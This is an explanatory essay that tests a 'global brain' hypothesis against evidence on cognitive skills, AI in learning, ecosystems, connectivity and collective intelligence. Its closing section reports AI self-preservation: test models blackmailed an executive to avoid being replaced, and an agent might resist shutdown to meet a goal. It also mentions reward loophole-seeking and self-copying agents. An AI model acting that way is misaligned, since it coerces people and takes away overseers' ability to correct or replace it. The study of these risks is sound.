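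Results elsewhere are mixed. A reported decline in France disappeared when researchers found that some questions had become harder for reasons unrelated to ability. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, checked for that problem and still found a fall in reasoning among German pupils. Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024), in *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g*, found gains in Austria between 2005 and 2018, ranging from the equivalent of about 3 IQ points in verbal comprehension to about 14 in numerical reasoning.

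Andrzejewski's team also suspected that people are becoming more specialised, so that someone good at one kind of task is less likely to be good at others. That would fit Spencer's picture of society as a body with specialised parts. But among the 1,392 Austrians, the link between abilities weakened only slightly, by an amount that chance could explain.

### Pupils and adults

Tests of reading and mathematics are closer to what people need in daily life, and their recent results are mostly poor. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a test of 15-year-olds called PISA, which in its latest round covered 760,000 pupils in 91 countries and economies. Between 2015 and 2025, average scores in OECD countries fell by 28 points in reading and 22 in mathematics, both to the lowest levels PISA has recorded (OECD, 2026). Pupils of this age gain about 20 points in a year of school,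 according to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, so the reading loss equals almost a year and a half of learning.

Reading scores peaked around 2012, a decade before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started this decline, though it may be making matters worse. According to the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, 46 per cent of pupils in member countries use chatbots for learning at least weekly. Pupils who use AI for tasks such as summarising and drafting score about 20 points lower in science than those who don't use it. However, struggling pupils may turn to AI more often, and pupils who use it weekly for general purposes do about as well as non-users.

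Adults' skills have also declined, though less uniformly. The OECD's *How adults' proficiency in key information-processing skills has changed* compares two surveys about a decade apart. Literacy rose in only two countries, stayed about the same in 14 and fell in 11. Numeracy rose in eight, stayed about the same in 12 and fell in seven. The OECD's *Adult skills in literacy and numeracy declining or stagnating* (2024) reports that in most countries the weakest tenth of adults got worse while the strongest tenth improved. Some adults' skills have therefore improved, but there hasn't been the broad rise that the hypothesis predicts.

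### What AI does to learning

Only experiments can separate the effect of AI from differences between pupils who choose to use it and those who don't, and good experiments are scarce. In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University reviewed a collection of 1,686 papers on AI in education and found 52 with strong evidence of cause and effect, most of them randomised trials. Summaries that pool weaker studies have reported far more positive results. According to Sawchuk (2026), in *The Research on AI in Education Is a Mess*, Patrick O'Neill, a professor at an Indiana community college, audited 14 summaries that reported benefits, and all of them failed basic standards. One combined a study of primary-school physical education with a study of simulations for medical students.

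The best-known trial in the Stanford review took place in Türkiye, where Hamsa Bastani and colleagues assigned about 1,000 high school pupils to practise mathematics with only a textbook, with an ordinary chatbot, or with a chatbot that gave hints instead of answers. *AI가 성적 올려준다는 착각*, a report in the Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun, gives the main results. Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better in practice than the textbook group, but 17 per cent worse in an exam without AI. Pupils with the hint-giving chatbot did 127 per cent better in practice, but only about as well as the textbook group in the exam.

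Other trials in the review gave varied results:

| Participants | Use of AI | Result against the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| 85 business students in Brazil | ChatGPT, used freely to prepare a presentation | Finished in 3.2 hours instead of 5.8, but did worse on a surprise test 45 days later |
| 344 pupils aged 14 and 15 in England | A chatbot instead of note-taking to study two texts | Understood and remembered less |
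| 6,997 pupils in US middle schools | An AI tutor on a mathematics practice site | No overall gain on a later test |
| 211 US undergraduates | AI to learn an unfamiliar topic and write an essay | Knew more, both immediately and a week later |
| 1,423 pupils in Sierra Leone | Gemini in half their mathematics lessons for eight weeks, in pairs and with a teacher | Scored 0.26 standard deviations higher |

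The gain in Sierra Leone would move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile, which is a good result for eight weeks. Teachers there set the objectives and led class discussions, so the trial tested a way of teaching as much as the software.

Students tend to learn more when they ask AI to explain things than when they ask it to do the work. In Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026), Susanna Loeb, one of the reviewers, compared AI to paper, whose effect on learning also depends on how people use it. But the pattern is not reliable. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation learned more than those whose chatbot offered hints first.

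A study of ordinary behaviour is more worrying than most of the trials. Researchers examined 3.2 million interactions on an American mathematics site before and after the release of ChatGPT. They compared problems written in words, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems based on graphs, which were harder to enter. After the release, older students spent less time on the written problems when unsupervised. On supervised tests, their odds of answering the written problems correctly fell by about 25 per cent relative to the graph problems. A student who used to get 80 per cent right would get about 75 per cent.

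Students are also poor judges of the effect. The English pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it more helpful, although they learned least with it. In a separate experiment, Brazilian middle-school pupils who had relied most on AI for one creative task did worse on the next than pupils who had never had it, according to EdexLive's *Stanford University review questions AI's role in student learning*. Nobody has yet followed such students long enough to know whether the gains or the losses last.

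### Better tools and weaker skills

A supporter of the hypothesis could welcome people losing unaided skills as an example of Schneider's "dissolvence". On this view, people who can't do arithmetic without a phone are perhaps becoming better integrated into something larger.

Falling skills might be evidence that people and machines are growing more interdependent, but they can't also be evidence that human minds are becoming more intelligent. If both rising and falling skills support the hypothesis, no test result could count against it.

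What happens to the person and the tool together depends on how each of them changes. Suppose the tool is right a fraction a of the time, and the person notices and corrects a fraction c of its mistakes. The share of answers that are still wrong is

(1 − a)(1 − c)

If the tool is right 80 per cent of the time and the person catches 60 per cent of its mistakes, 8 per cent of the answers are wrong. If the tool improves to 95 per cent while the person, out of practice, catches only 30 per cent, the share of wrong answers falls to 3.5 per cent. The pair then does its usual work better, even though the person has become worse at catching mistakes.

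The result changes on unfamiliar problems, where both versions of the tool might be right only half the time. The more skilled person would leave 20 per cent of the answers wrong, and the less skilled one 35 per cent. Intelligence here includes coping with varied conditions, so a person and tool that together do better on routine problems but worse on unfamiliar ones have not clearly become more intelligent. The trade-off may still be worthwhile, as it has been with calculators, which rarely fail in unfamiliar ways.

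Weaker skills would therefore damage the hypothesis most where it relies on human judgement. Heylighen expects people and AI to make up for each other's limits, and Weyl, Evans and White expect people to check what AI produces. PISA found particularly steep falls since 2022 in evaluating information and connecting several sources, both of which this checking requires.

### Whether life regulates the planet

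People who say that the biosphere is becoming more intelligent may mean that life regulates the Earth, that humans watch ecosystems more closely, or that ecosystems are coping better. The British scientist James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis argued in the 1970s that life regulates the Earth. Their Gaia hypothesis holds that living things keep the planet habitable through negative feedback, in which a change sets off a response that opposes it.

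Critics such as Richard Dawkins objected that this gave evolution a purpose. In 1983 Lovelock and Andrew Watson answered with Daisyworld, an imaginary planet where only dark and pale daisies grow. Dark daisies absorb sunlight and warm their surroundings, while pale ones reflect it and cool them. When the sun is dim, dark daisies do better because they stay warmer, and as they spread they warm the planet. As the sun brightens, pale daisies take over and cool it. The daisies keep the temperature close to what suits them over a wide range of sunlight, without any purpose or planning.

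The real Earth has kept liquid oceans for most of its history while the Sun has grown roughly 30 per cent brighter, so something has kept its temperature in check. Part of the explanation is a process that can happen without life, though plants and microbes speed it up. In a warmer climate, rain and rock remove more carbon dioxide from the air, which cools the planet. Luck may explain some of the stability too, since people would not exist if the planet had frozen or boiled. Life has also caused upheavals. When microbes filled the air with oxygen about 2.5 billion years ago, they may have destroyed the methane that kept the planet warm and set off a worldwide ice age.

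The Daisyworld model shows that regulation can arise without anything that represents a goal, much as a marble settles at the bottom of a bowl. This counters the objection that a self-regulating biosphere would need a purpose, but it also makes it harder to argue that the biosphere is intelligent.

### Where the Earth stands now

Frank, Grinspoon and Walker (2022), in *Intelligence as a planetary scale process*, argue that there can be more to it than that. On a lifeless planet, oxygen may rise and fall, but the change means nothing to anyone. Living things respond to oxygen in ways that affect their survival, so for them it carries information. A planet is intelligent, in their sense, when it acquires and applies collective knowledge on a planetary scale and this knowledge becomes part of how its air, water and life work. They describe four stages:

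| Stage | When | Relation to the planet |
|---|---|---|
| Immature biosphere | before about 2.5 billion years ago | Life is too weak to shape the planet much |
| Mature biosphere | from then until the industrial age | Life shapes the air and oceans and may help to stabilise them |
| Immature technosphere | now | Technology changes the planet without intending to |
| Mature technosphere | not yet | A civilisation deliberately keeps itself and the biosphere stable |

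In the best-known account of planetary intelligence, Frank and his co-authors rank today's Earth as less intelligent than the Earth before industry. A mature biosphere maintained the conditions it needed, but industrial civilisation is undermining those conditions through the technosphere, which is the world's technology taken as one system, including the institutions that run it.

To express the danger, they use a ratio from an earlier model of a civilisation and its climate:

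γ = (S × P × N)/(B × ΔT)

S is the climate's sensitivity to carbon dioxide, P is the amount each person emits, and N is the largest population the planet can hold. Their product is the rate at which a civilisation of that size warms its planet. B is the natural birth rate, and ΔT is the warming that the civilisation can bear. Suppose a civilisation can bear 3 degrees of warming and warms its planet by 0.12 degrees a year. It reaches its limit in 25 years. If its birth rate is 2 per cent, its population takes about 50 years to grow substantially, so γ, the ratio of the two times, is 2. Whenever γ is above 1, the climate changes faster than the population does. In one run of the model, the population fell by half within three centuries. Cleaner energy can reduce γ by lowering P.

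The University of Rochester, where Frank works, calls the paper a self-described "thought experiment", and it ranks the stages using a diagram rather than data. As one example, Frank and colleagues suggest that underground fungi may direct nutrients to trees under stress, but in 2023 Justine Karst and colleagues found that scientists had often overstated the evidence for such exchanges in forests.

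### Watching ecosystems more closely

People observe the living world better than they used to. Satellites measure plant growth everywhere on land, almost 4,000 drifting floats record the temperature of the upper ocean, and software identifies birds from recordings of their songs. This is a modest beginning of what Vinge called Digital Gaia. David Turner, an ecologist in Oregon, expects technology to give the biosphere something like a sensory system. In *The Symbiotic Technobiosphere*, Turner (2026) hopes that technology and the biosphere will become partners, like the fungus and the alga in a lichen. He thinks technology is mostly a parasite at present, because it uses more than a quarter of what land plants grow and rapidly depletes the rest of nature.

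Better observation helps only if somebody acts on it. In 2004 loggers and ranchers cleared about 27,800 square kilometres of the Brazilian Amazon. Brazil then began using satellite images to send inspectors to new clearings within weeks, protected more land and restricted credit to offenders. By 2012 the yearly loss had fallen to about 4,600 square kilometres. Later governments weakened enforcement, and by 2021 the loss had risen to about 13,000, even though the satellites had improved. The loss fell again after a new government restored enforcement in 2023.

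Brazil's institutions became better and then worse at protecting the Amazon during those years, but the forest's own intelligence didn't change. The Amazon therefore belongs mainly with the evidence on governments.

### How ecosystems are doing

Most broad measures of ecological health are getting worse. Scientists have defined nine planetary boundaries, which are limits on pressures such as climate change, fertiliser pollution and species loss. Crossing them risks pushing the Earth out of the stable state in which farming developed. The Potsdam Institute's *Planetary Health Check 2025* found that people had crossed seven of the nine, including ocean acidification for the first time. Only ozone depletion and fine-particle air pollution remained within the limits.

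WWF's *Living Planet Report 2024* found an average fall of 73 per cent between 1970 and 2020 in the wildlife populations it tracks. This figure averages the proportional change in each population and doesn't measure the fall in the total number of animals. If one population falls from 100 animals to 10 while another grows from 100 to 190, the total is unchanged, but the index multiplies the two ratios and takes the square root, √(0.1 × 1.9), which gives 0.44, a fall of 56 per cent. In 2020 Brian Leung and colleagues showed that the decline in an earlier version of the index came from collapses in fewer than 3 per cent of the populations. Those collapses are still bad news, but they don't amount to a general decline.

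Some species have recovered. In October 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature moved the green turtle from "endangered" to "least concern", after people had spent decades protecting its beaches and reducing accidental catches.

Forests allow a more direct test of whether the biosphere is getting better at coping. A healthy forest returns quickly to its usual state after a drought. Satellites can detect slower recovery because much of one month's damage is still visible the next. If 90 per cent of the damage remains after each month, for example, the forest takes more than six months to recover from half of it. Chris Boulton and colleagues (2022) found that more than three-quarters of the Amazon had been recovering more slowly since the early 2000s. In the same year, Giovanni Forzieri and colleagues found that recovery had also slowed in tropical, dry and temperate forests,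 but had sped up on average in the far north.

The growth of machine intelligence adds to the pressure. Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. That was about 1.7 per cent of world demand, which the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* puts at 28,600 terawatt-hours. The IEA projects that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours in 2030, around 3 per cent of world demand. Each AI task needs much less energy than before, but the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that the power use of AI-focused data centres is set to triple by 2030, because more people use AI and agents need a lot of power.

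This is a small burden compared with farming. At the recent world average for emissions per unit of electricity, the extra 465 terawatt-hours would add about 210 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, or a little over half a per cent of the world's energy emissions. Still, it is an example of how a gain in one of the hypothesis's four domains can harm another.

Much of the evidence that the biosphere is becoming more intelligent describes human monitoring in different terms, and the rest is a hope that people will use what they observe to look after the planet. The claim has therefore not been shown to be true. If forests in general went back to recovering faster after droughts as severe as today's, that would be evidence of a change in the biosphere itself.

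People have already managed something like the mature technosphere in one case, the protection of the ozone layer. The layer has begun to recover under the Montreal Protocol, and the World Meteorological Organization expects the Antarctic ozone hole to close around 2066. Frank and colleagues call this a "nascent" example of planetary intelligence because separate governments still made the decisions.

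## Does tighter connection make the whole more intelligent?

People's unaided skills and most ecosystems do not seem to be improving, but the whole network could become more intelligent if its parts worked together better. Supporters of the hypothesis expect closer connection to make this happen. Connection lets people share what they know, but also copy one another's mistakes.

### Whether interdependence is rising

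The United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU (2026), estimates that 6.3 billion people use the Internet, or 76 per cent of the world's population, up from 74 per cent in 2025. The share was 15 per cent in 2005 and passed 50 per cent in 2019, according to ABC Color's *La tasa de personas conectadas a internet en el mundo* (2026). In low-income countries, the share is still 32 per cent.

AI use is lower but growing. In the second quarter of 2026, 18.8 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI tool, up from 17.8 per cent in the previous quarter, according to Microsoft figures in Infobae's *El 18,8 % de la población en edad de trabajar* (2026). Microsoft bases these estimates on data from its own products, adjusted for market share and Internet access (*Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights*, 2026). The one-point rise could partly reflect those adjustments.

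Economic ties have stopped growing relative to domestic activity. The *DHL Global Connectedness Report 2026* (Altman and Bastian, 2026) compares the trade, capital, information and people that cross borders with those that stay at home. On its scale, 0 per cent means nothing crosses a border and 100 per cent means borders and distance make no difference. The world reached a record 25 per cent in 2022 and was still at about that level in 2025. Since 2023, a decline in capital flows has roughly cancelled small gains in the other three. The slowdown in information flows matters more for a global brain than the total does. These flows had grown fastest over two decades, but they have slowed since 2021, and scientists now collaborate less across borders.

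DHL, which makes money from international deliveries, commissioned the report, but the report's main finding is consistent with figures from the World Trade Organization (WTO). The WTO expects goods trade to grow by 3.9 per cent in 2026.

The United States and China are separating economically, with trade between them falling from 3.6 per cent of world trade in 2015 to 2.0 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025, according to NYU Stern's *Globalization Holds Firm at a Record Level* (2026). Other countries have mostly not followed. The Business Times' *WTO lifts goods trade forecast on AI boom but cuts services outlook* (2026) quotes the WTO's finding that the gap between rival blocs is no longer widening. Even the American separation from China is partly superficial, since goods the United States imports from third countries often contain Chinese parts.

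Blocked sites and shutdowns divide the Internet in a different way. China blocks Google and many other foreign sites, and the campaign group Access Now counted 296 deliberate shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. The number of people online can therefore rise while the share of the Internet they have in common shrinks.

None of these figures directly measures interdependence. A country that buys gas from six suppliers may import more than a country with a single pipeline, yet depend less on any one seller. In the first half of 2026, conflict cut the Middle East's crude oil exports by about 24 per cent and its liquefied natural gas exports by 47 per cent. Other suppliers sold more, so world exports of crude oil fell by only about 6 per cent and those of liquefied natural gas by 1 per cent, according to Global Times' *WTO raises 2026 global merchandise trade growth forecast to 3.9 pct* (2026).

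Dependence on trade in AI equipment is growing. The Business Times reports that chips, servers and similar goods now make up 14.8 per cent of goods trade, about twice their share before 2024, and that ten traders handled some 85 per cent of exports in 2025. A blockade of one of them would do far more damage than it would have ten years ago. Overall, digital dependence is clearly rising, while economic dependence has levelled off and become more concentrated in some goods.

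### Do groups have a general intelligence?

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern as a general factor. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues looked for the same pattern in groups. They put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave each group varied tasks, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and dividing up limited resources.

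A single factor explained 43 per cent of the variation in scores among the 40 groups in the first study, and 44 per cent among the 152 groups in the second. In the first study, a group's score on this factor also correlated at 0.52 with how well it later played draughts against a computer. The members' average intelligence correlated only weakly with the factor (0.15 across the two studies). Groups did better if their members were good at reading emotions from photographs of people's eyes (0.26), and worse if a few members did most of the talking (−0.41).

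This study is the best-known experimental support for the idea that a group has an ability of its own, which depends on how its members interact. Two papers challenged it in 2017. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson reanalysed data from this and later studies and found that performance on many of the tasks had little to do with any general factor. In their simulations, a few groups that barely tried were enough to make such a factor appear. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta tested 312 people and found that individual IQ accounted for about 80 per cent of the differences between groups, while taking turns made no measurable difference.

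Christoph Riedl and colleagues, including Woolley, replied with *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), which pools 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. They found the general factor again, and the way members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. The larger sample strengthens the evidence that the factor exists, but researchers still dispute how much of it comes from having clever members. The studies also cover only small groups that share a task for a few hours. Billions of people with no common task might not have a general ability of this kind.

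### When people see one another's answers

Large crowds can be accurate without working together, because one person's overestimate cancels another's underestimate. Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) tested what happens when people in a crowd see each other's guesses. They asked 144 students in Zurich questions such as how long the border between Switzerland and Italy is, and paid them for accuracy. The students answered each question five times, and some saw the others' estimates, or the average, between rounds. Those students' answers moved closer together and they became more confident, but as a group they became no more accurate.

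Influence can also make a crowd's choices arbitrary. Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They divided many of the listeners among eight "worlds" and showed them how often others in the same world had downloaded each song. Popular songs became more dominant than they were among listeners who saw no counts, and different songs won in different worlds, with one song coming first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still had some effect, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well. Bollen and Heylighen's word network had a similar problem, because links near the top of a list tended to stay there.

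Yet sharing answers sometimes helps. Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola (2017) arranged people in networks of 40 in which each person saw the estimates of four others. The group's average became more accurate because the people furthest from the truth tended to revise their answers most. In networks where everyone could see one central person, the group moved towards that person's opinion, and the average improved only if that opinion lay in the direction of the truth.

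### A thousand people and five AI models

People's errors also become alike when they all consult the same source. The cost is easy to calculate if everyone's estimates scatter equally widely around the right answer. For n estimates that each have variance V, and whose errors have correlation r with one another,

variance of the average = V × (1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

If people's errors are independent, the correlation between them, r, is 0, and averaging 1,000 estimates divides the variance by 1,000. If r is 0.2, averaging 1,000 estimates reduces the variance only about as much as averaging 5 independent ones. Ten estimates are already equivalent to 3.6 independent ones, and a million are still equivalent to only about 5, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r. An error that everybody makes in the same direction is worse, since averaging does not reduce it at all.

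Different AI models give very similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues asked more than 70 language models open-ended questions. They asked 25 of the models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and nearly all the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". Elliot Kim and colleagues compared over 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Errors were especially similar among the more accurate models, even those from different companies.

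Suppose 1,000 people forecast next year's electric car sales, first alone and then with help from one of five AI models, with 200 people using each model. The help halves the variance of each person's error. But the correlation between two people's errors is now 0.6 if they use the same model and 0.4 if they use different ones, or about 0.44 on average across all pairs.

| | Variance of one person's error | Average correlation | Variance of the crowd's error |
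|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| With one of five AI models | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.22 |

Although every person forecasts better with AI, the crowd forecasts slightly worse. It is equivalent to only 2.3 independent people, compared with 5 without AI. The correlations in this example are invented, because the studies measured how alike the models are, not how alike their users become. People who argue with a model or give it facts of their own will copy fewer of its errors.

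There is evidence of the same trade-off in writing. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) gave some writers ideas from an AI model for very short stories. Readers rated these writers' stories higher on average, but the stories were more alike.

### Teams of people and AI

AI can also contribute knowledge that people lack. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the most thorough review of how well the two work together, covering 106 experiments. On average, teams of people and AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

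Teams of people and AI usually did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person usually made the results worse when the AI was better. Suppose a program diagnoses 90 per cent of cases correctly and a doctor 80 per cent. The doctor improves the result only if she overrules the program mainly when it is wrong, and the experiments suggest that people are poor at judging when to do so. Teams did worst on decisions and showed signs of gains on creative work, though few of the experiments involved the latter.

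The experiments in the review came out between January 2020 and mid-2023, so they used much weaker AI than today's. AI now outperforms people on many more tasks, so its progress doesn't make the findings more encouraging for people.

Two later studies had better results. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Nikolas Zöller and colleagues combined doctors' diagnoses of 2,133 written medical cases with those of five language models. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models, because doctors and models made different kinds of mistakes. The researchers combined the answers by a fixed rule, so the doctors didn't have to decide when to trust the AI.

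*The Cybernetic Teammate* (2025), by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, describes an experiment with 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble developing new product ideas. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce ideas in the top tenth. A second person was therefore still useful for finding the best ideas, though a company content with good ones might employ one person instead of two.

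### A society of AI agents

*Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.36 million posts and 3.16 million comments by 174,458 agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, between January and March 2026. Although the agents could all write fluently, 93.5 per cent of posts received no reply.

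The researchers were interested in "higher-order" interactions, which involve at least three participants. They scored each such discussion by how evenly active its members were:

score = 1 − (average difference in activity between two members)/(2 × average activity)

An agent's activity is the number of discussions it joined anywhere on the site. A discussion scores 1 if its agents are equally active, for example if three agents have each joined 10 discussions. If one has joined 100 and the others only one each, the score is about 0.03. Discussions averaged 0.41 on Moltbook and 0.52 on Reddit. Face-to-face meetings at a conference, where badges recorded who stood near whom, averaged 0.69. Lu and colleagues conclude that a few very active agents broadcast to spectators who ignore one another, which prevents the agents from developing shared behaviour. In their view, the way agents are connected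 limits a society more than their individual ability does.

But the score does not measure what happens inside a discussion. A careful conversation between one very active agent and two newcomers would score close to zero even if all three spoke equally.

A set of 1,040 simulations tested how structure affects the spread of a habit among 100 simple agents. Groups could block the habit as well as spread it. When 5 per cent of agents started with the habit, it reached about 91 per cent of them if they met in pairs, but only 2 per cent if they met in groups of three. When 15 per cent started with it, groups of three reached 97 per cent. This sudden jump follows from the rules, which let one agent pass the habit on in a pair but required a majority of a group's members to have it already.

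They also ran small discussions among 22 language models about whether to adopt a rule that everyone state their confidence as a percentage and number their reasons. The structure scores inevitably hardly varied between models, because the researchers had assigned the agents to groups. But the agents' behavior varied enormously. Under the same conditions, almost all agents running GPT-5.4 adopted the rule, while almost none running GLM-5 did.

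Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they measured whether agents adopted habits, not whether they solved problems, and that they had data from only one network of agents. Moltbook's design may explain the unanswered posts, and four automatic checks flagged two-thirds of its agents as probably belonging to coordinated groups of fake accounts. The unanswered posts are still the most telling result, because over a hundred thousand capable agents had a shared medium and mostly did not use it to work together.

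### One failure, many victims

Close connection also changes how systems fail. Homer-Dixon, Walker and colleagues (2015), in *Synchronous failure*, describe crises in which several systems fail together because the stresses on them are linked. They blame the growing scale of the economy relative to nature, faster and denser connections, and the spread of the same technologies and practices everywhere. In the food and energy crisis of 2008, one of their cases, expensive oil raised the price of fertiliser and let farmers earn more by selling maize for fuel, so food prices rose too.

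Their most worrying argument is that if a crisis reaches every society at once, none can help the others recover. After most past disasters, societies that had escaped the damage could send food, money and expertise. They accept that connections also speed up repairs, as connections to the other oil and gas suppliers did in 2026. They have not shown that synchronous crises are becoming more common, since they only give examples and leave it to others to count crises over a longer period.

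In an earlier speech, *Synchronous Failure*, Homer-Dixon recommended looser connections in some places. Factories could keep more spare parts, regions could produce more of their own food and energy, and systems could pass things on more slowly so that people had time to think. All of this costs money in a normal year, so a company that does it alone may lose business to rivals that don't.

The outages of November 2026 looked at first like a synchronous failure. A fault at Microsoft interrupted email and other services in 74 countries and territories, according to CityNews' *The Outage Flu of 2026* (2026). Canadian hospitals, the Philippine Supreme Court and Australia's spy agency were among those affected. On 13 November, a fault in the US Federal Aviation Administration's network stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours. JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency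 also had failures within days. The AI researcher Rohit Krishnan judged it the worst run of outages since August 2013, according to TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026).

The US government and the companies said they had found no evidence that the outages shared a cause or came from a cyberattack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026). The companies gave separate explanations, including a hidden defect in a network fix at Microsoft and a faulty internal update at Apple. Unrelated events can cluster by chance. If major outages happened at random, about one a week on average, a week with at least five would occur roughly every five years.

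AI may be indirectly linked to the NSA's outage. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed it on urgent repairs to flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and AI had helped find those flaws. Microsoft said its own outage was not caused by AI.

The cluster of outages is therefore weak evidence for synchronous failure, though each large outage is good evidence that many services depend on shared systems. In October a power fault at one Google data centre in London disrupted card payments across Europe for customers of the financial company Revolut. Heylighen expects this kind of instability to lead to better control, and the European Union now has rules on how well financial firms' technology must withstand faults.

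Organisations have good reasons to accept the risk. Suppose ten hospitals run their own email systems and each system fails one day a year. Together they lose ten hospital-days a year, but seldom two on the same date. If they all move to one provider that fails one day every two years, they lose an average of five hospital-days a year, but every failure affects all ten at once and none can take over another's work.

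### When connection helps

Connection makes a group more intelligent when its members know different things, make independent errors and have a good way of combining their answers. It does harm when members copy one another too soon, depend on one source or cannot tell good answers from bad. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026), a review of research on people and AI, explains that the details depend on the task.

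On an easy problem, each improvement leads towards the best answer, so a group does best if good ideas reach everyone quickly. A hard problem has many solutions that look good until someone finds a better one. If everyone immediately copies the first decent solution, the group stops looking for a better one. Several experiments have found that loosely connected groups do better on such problems, particularly when the best solution combines ideas that people have developed separately.

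Tighter connection sometimes helps a group solve problems. Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) gave groups of 16 people a hard search problem in 256 online experiments and found that the networks that spread information fastest did best. Copying apparently helped more by saving effort than it hurt by reducing variety. Because the effect can vary, a network designer would have to test a network on the specific problem it is meant to solve.

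A little randomness can also help a group solve a problem. Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis (2017) had groups of people choose colours so that no two neighbours in a network matched, though each person could see only their own neighbours. Three simple programs that sometimes chose at random, placed in central positions, cut the typical time to a solution by more than half. Their random choices broke up arrangements that suited a few neighbours but prevented the whole group from finishing.

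Hemmatian and colleagues report that connected groups reliably reach agreement, but reliably reach the right answer only if a few members don't dominate. People can correct for such dominance if they learn who has been right. In experiments by Abdullah Almaatouq and colleagues (2020), people who saw how accurate others had been and could choose whom to follow did better than people in fixed networks.

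The world's weather services meet most of these conditions. They share measurements from satellites, ships and balloons within hours, but several run their own forecasting models. Forecasters compare the results and soon learn which models were wrong, and an average of several models is usually more accurate than any one of them. People who ask a handful of similar AI models for advice on a career or an investment are just as well connected, but their advice is much less independent, and it may take years to find out whether it was good.

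## What a global brain would mean for people

Many people already ask AI models for advice, and some now leave whole tasks to AI agents. Heylighen is more hopeful than most about where this leads, and expects people and AI to become partners in the network. He thinks AI has no interests of its own that could turn it against people.

### Why Heylighen expects a partnership

Heylighen's argument starts from how living things came to value anything. An animal has to keep finding food and repairing its body, and those that did this badly died out. The survivors' descendants carry internal guides that steer them away from harmful choices before those choices kill them. A bitter taste, for example, makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Heylighen follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in calling such guides "vicarious selectors", because they act in place of natural selection. Animals also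 competed for food and mates, so many evolved a drive to dominate others.

A language model has no such history. If the power fails, the model stops, and the data centre's staff get it running again. Its goals come from the people who use it. Developers and customers keep the models they find useful, which favours models that please people over models that compete with them. Heylighen therefore worries more that models will flatter people than that they will conquer them, and mentions people whose chatbots encouraged their delusions or suicide.

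He also thinks that models absorb human values along with human knowledge, because both shape what people write. A model continuing the sentence "Killing innocent people is" will almost certainly choose a word like "wrong". He therefore rejects Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", which holds that an AI could combine high intelligence with almost any goal. A language model asked to make as many paperclips as possible would not propose using human bodies as raw material, since nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. If people and AI share most of their values, they can cooperate, and Heylighen expects them to cooperate better the more closely those values match.

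### Goals that last

This explains well why a chatbot that waits for questions doesn't plot against the person asking them. It is less reassuring about agents, because a goal can have side effects wherever it came from. Suppose a company tells an agent to keep its website running for a year. The agent will fail if somebody switches it off before the year ends, so avoiding shutdown would help it meet the goal even if it has no survival instinct.

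In 2025 Aengus Lynch and colleagues, working with Anthropic, tested 16 models in situations of this kind. In one, a model had control of an email account at a fictional company and learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace the model that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 threatened to expose the affair in 96 per cent of the runs. Heylighen discusses a similar case, in which an AI blackmails its user's boss to save the user's job, and he trusts developers to prevent such behaviour through training.

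The experimenters had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and developers have since replaced those models, so the figure doesn't predict how today's agents behave at work. It does show that learning from human writing doesn't guarantee decent behavior, since people have written a great deal about blackmail, even if most disapprove of it. Developers also train many agents by rewarding correct results, and Heylighen himself warns that rewarding a single measure encourages an AI to look for loopholes.

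His most important concession, at the end of his paper, is to accept the warning by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that selection among self-copying agents would favour those that spread best. He adds that such agents might compete with people for electricity, and concludes that giving agents the power to replicate is probably a bad idea. Evans and his co-authors, by contrast, treat self-copying as a normal way for agents to divide up a task. Copies that last for an afternoon are fairly safe, since nothing they do affects which agents exist next month. The risk grows if copies persist, differ from one another and pay for their own computing power.

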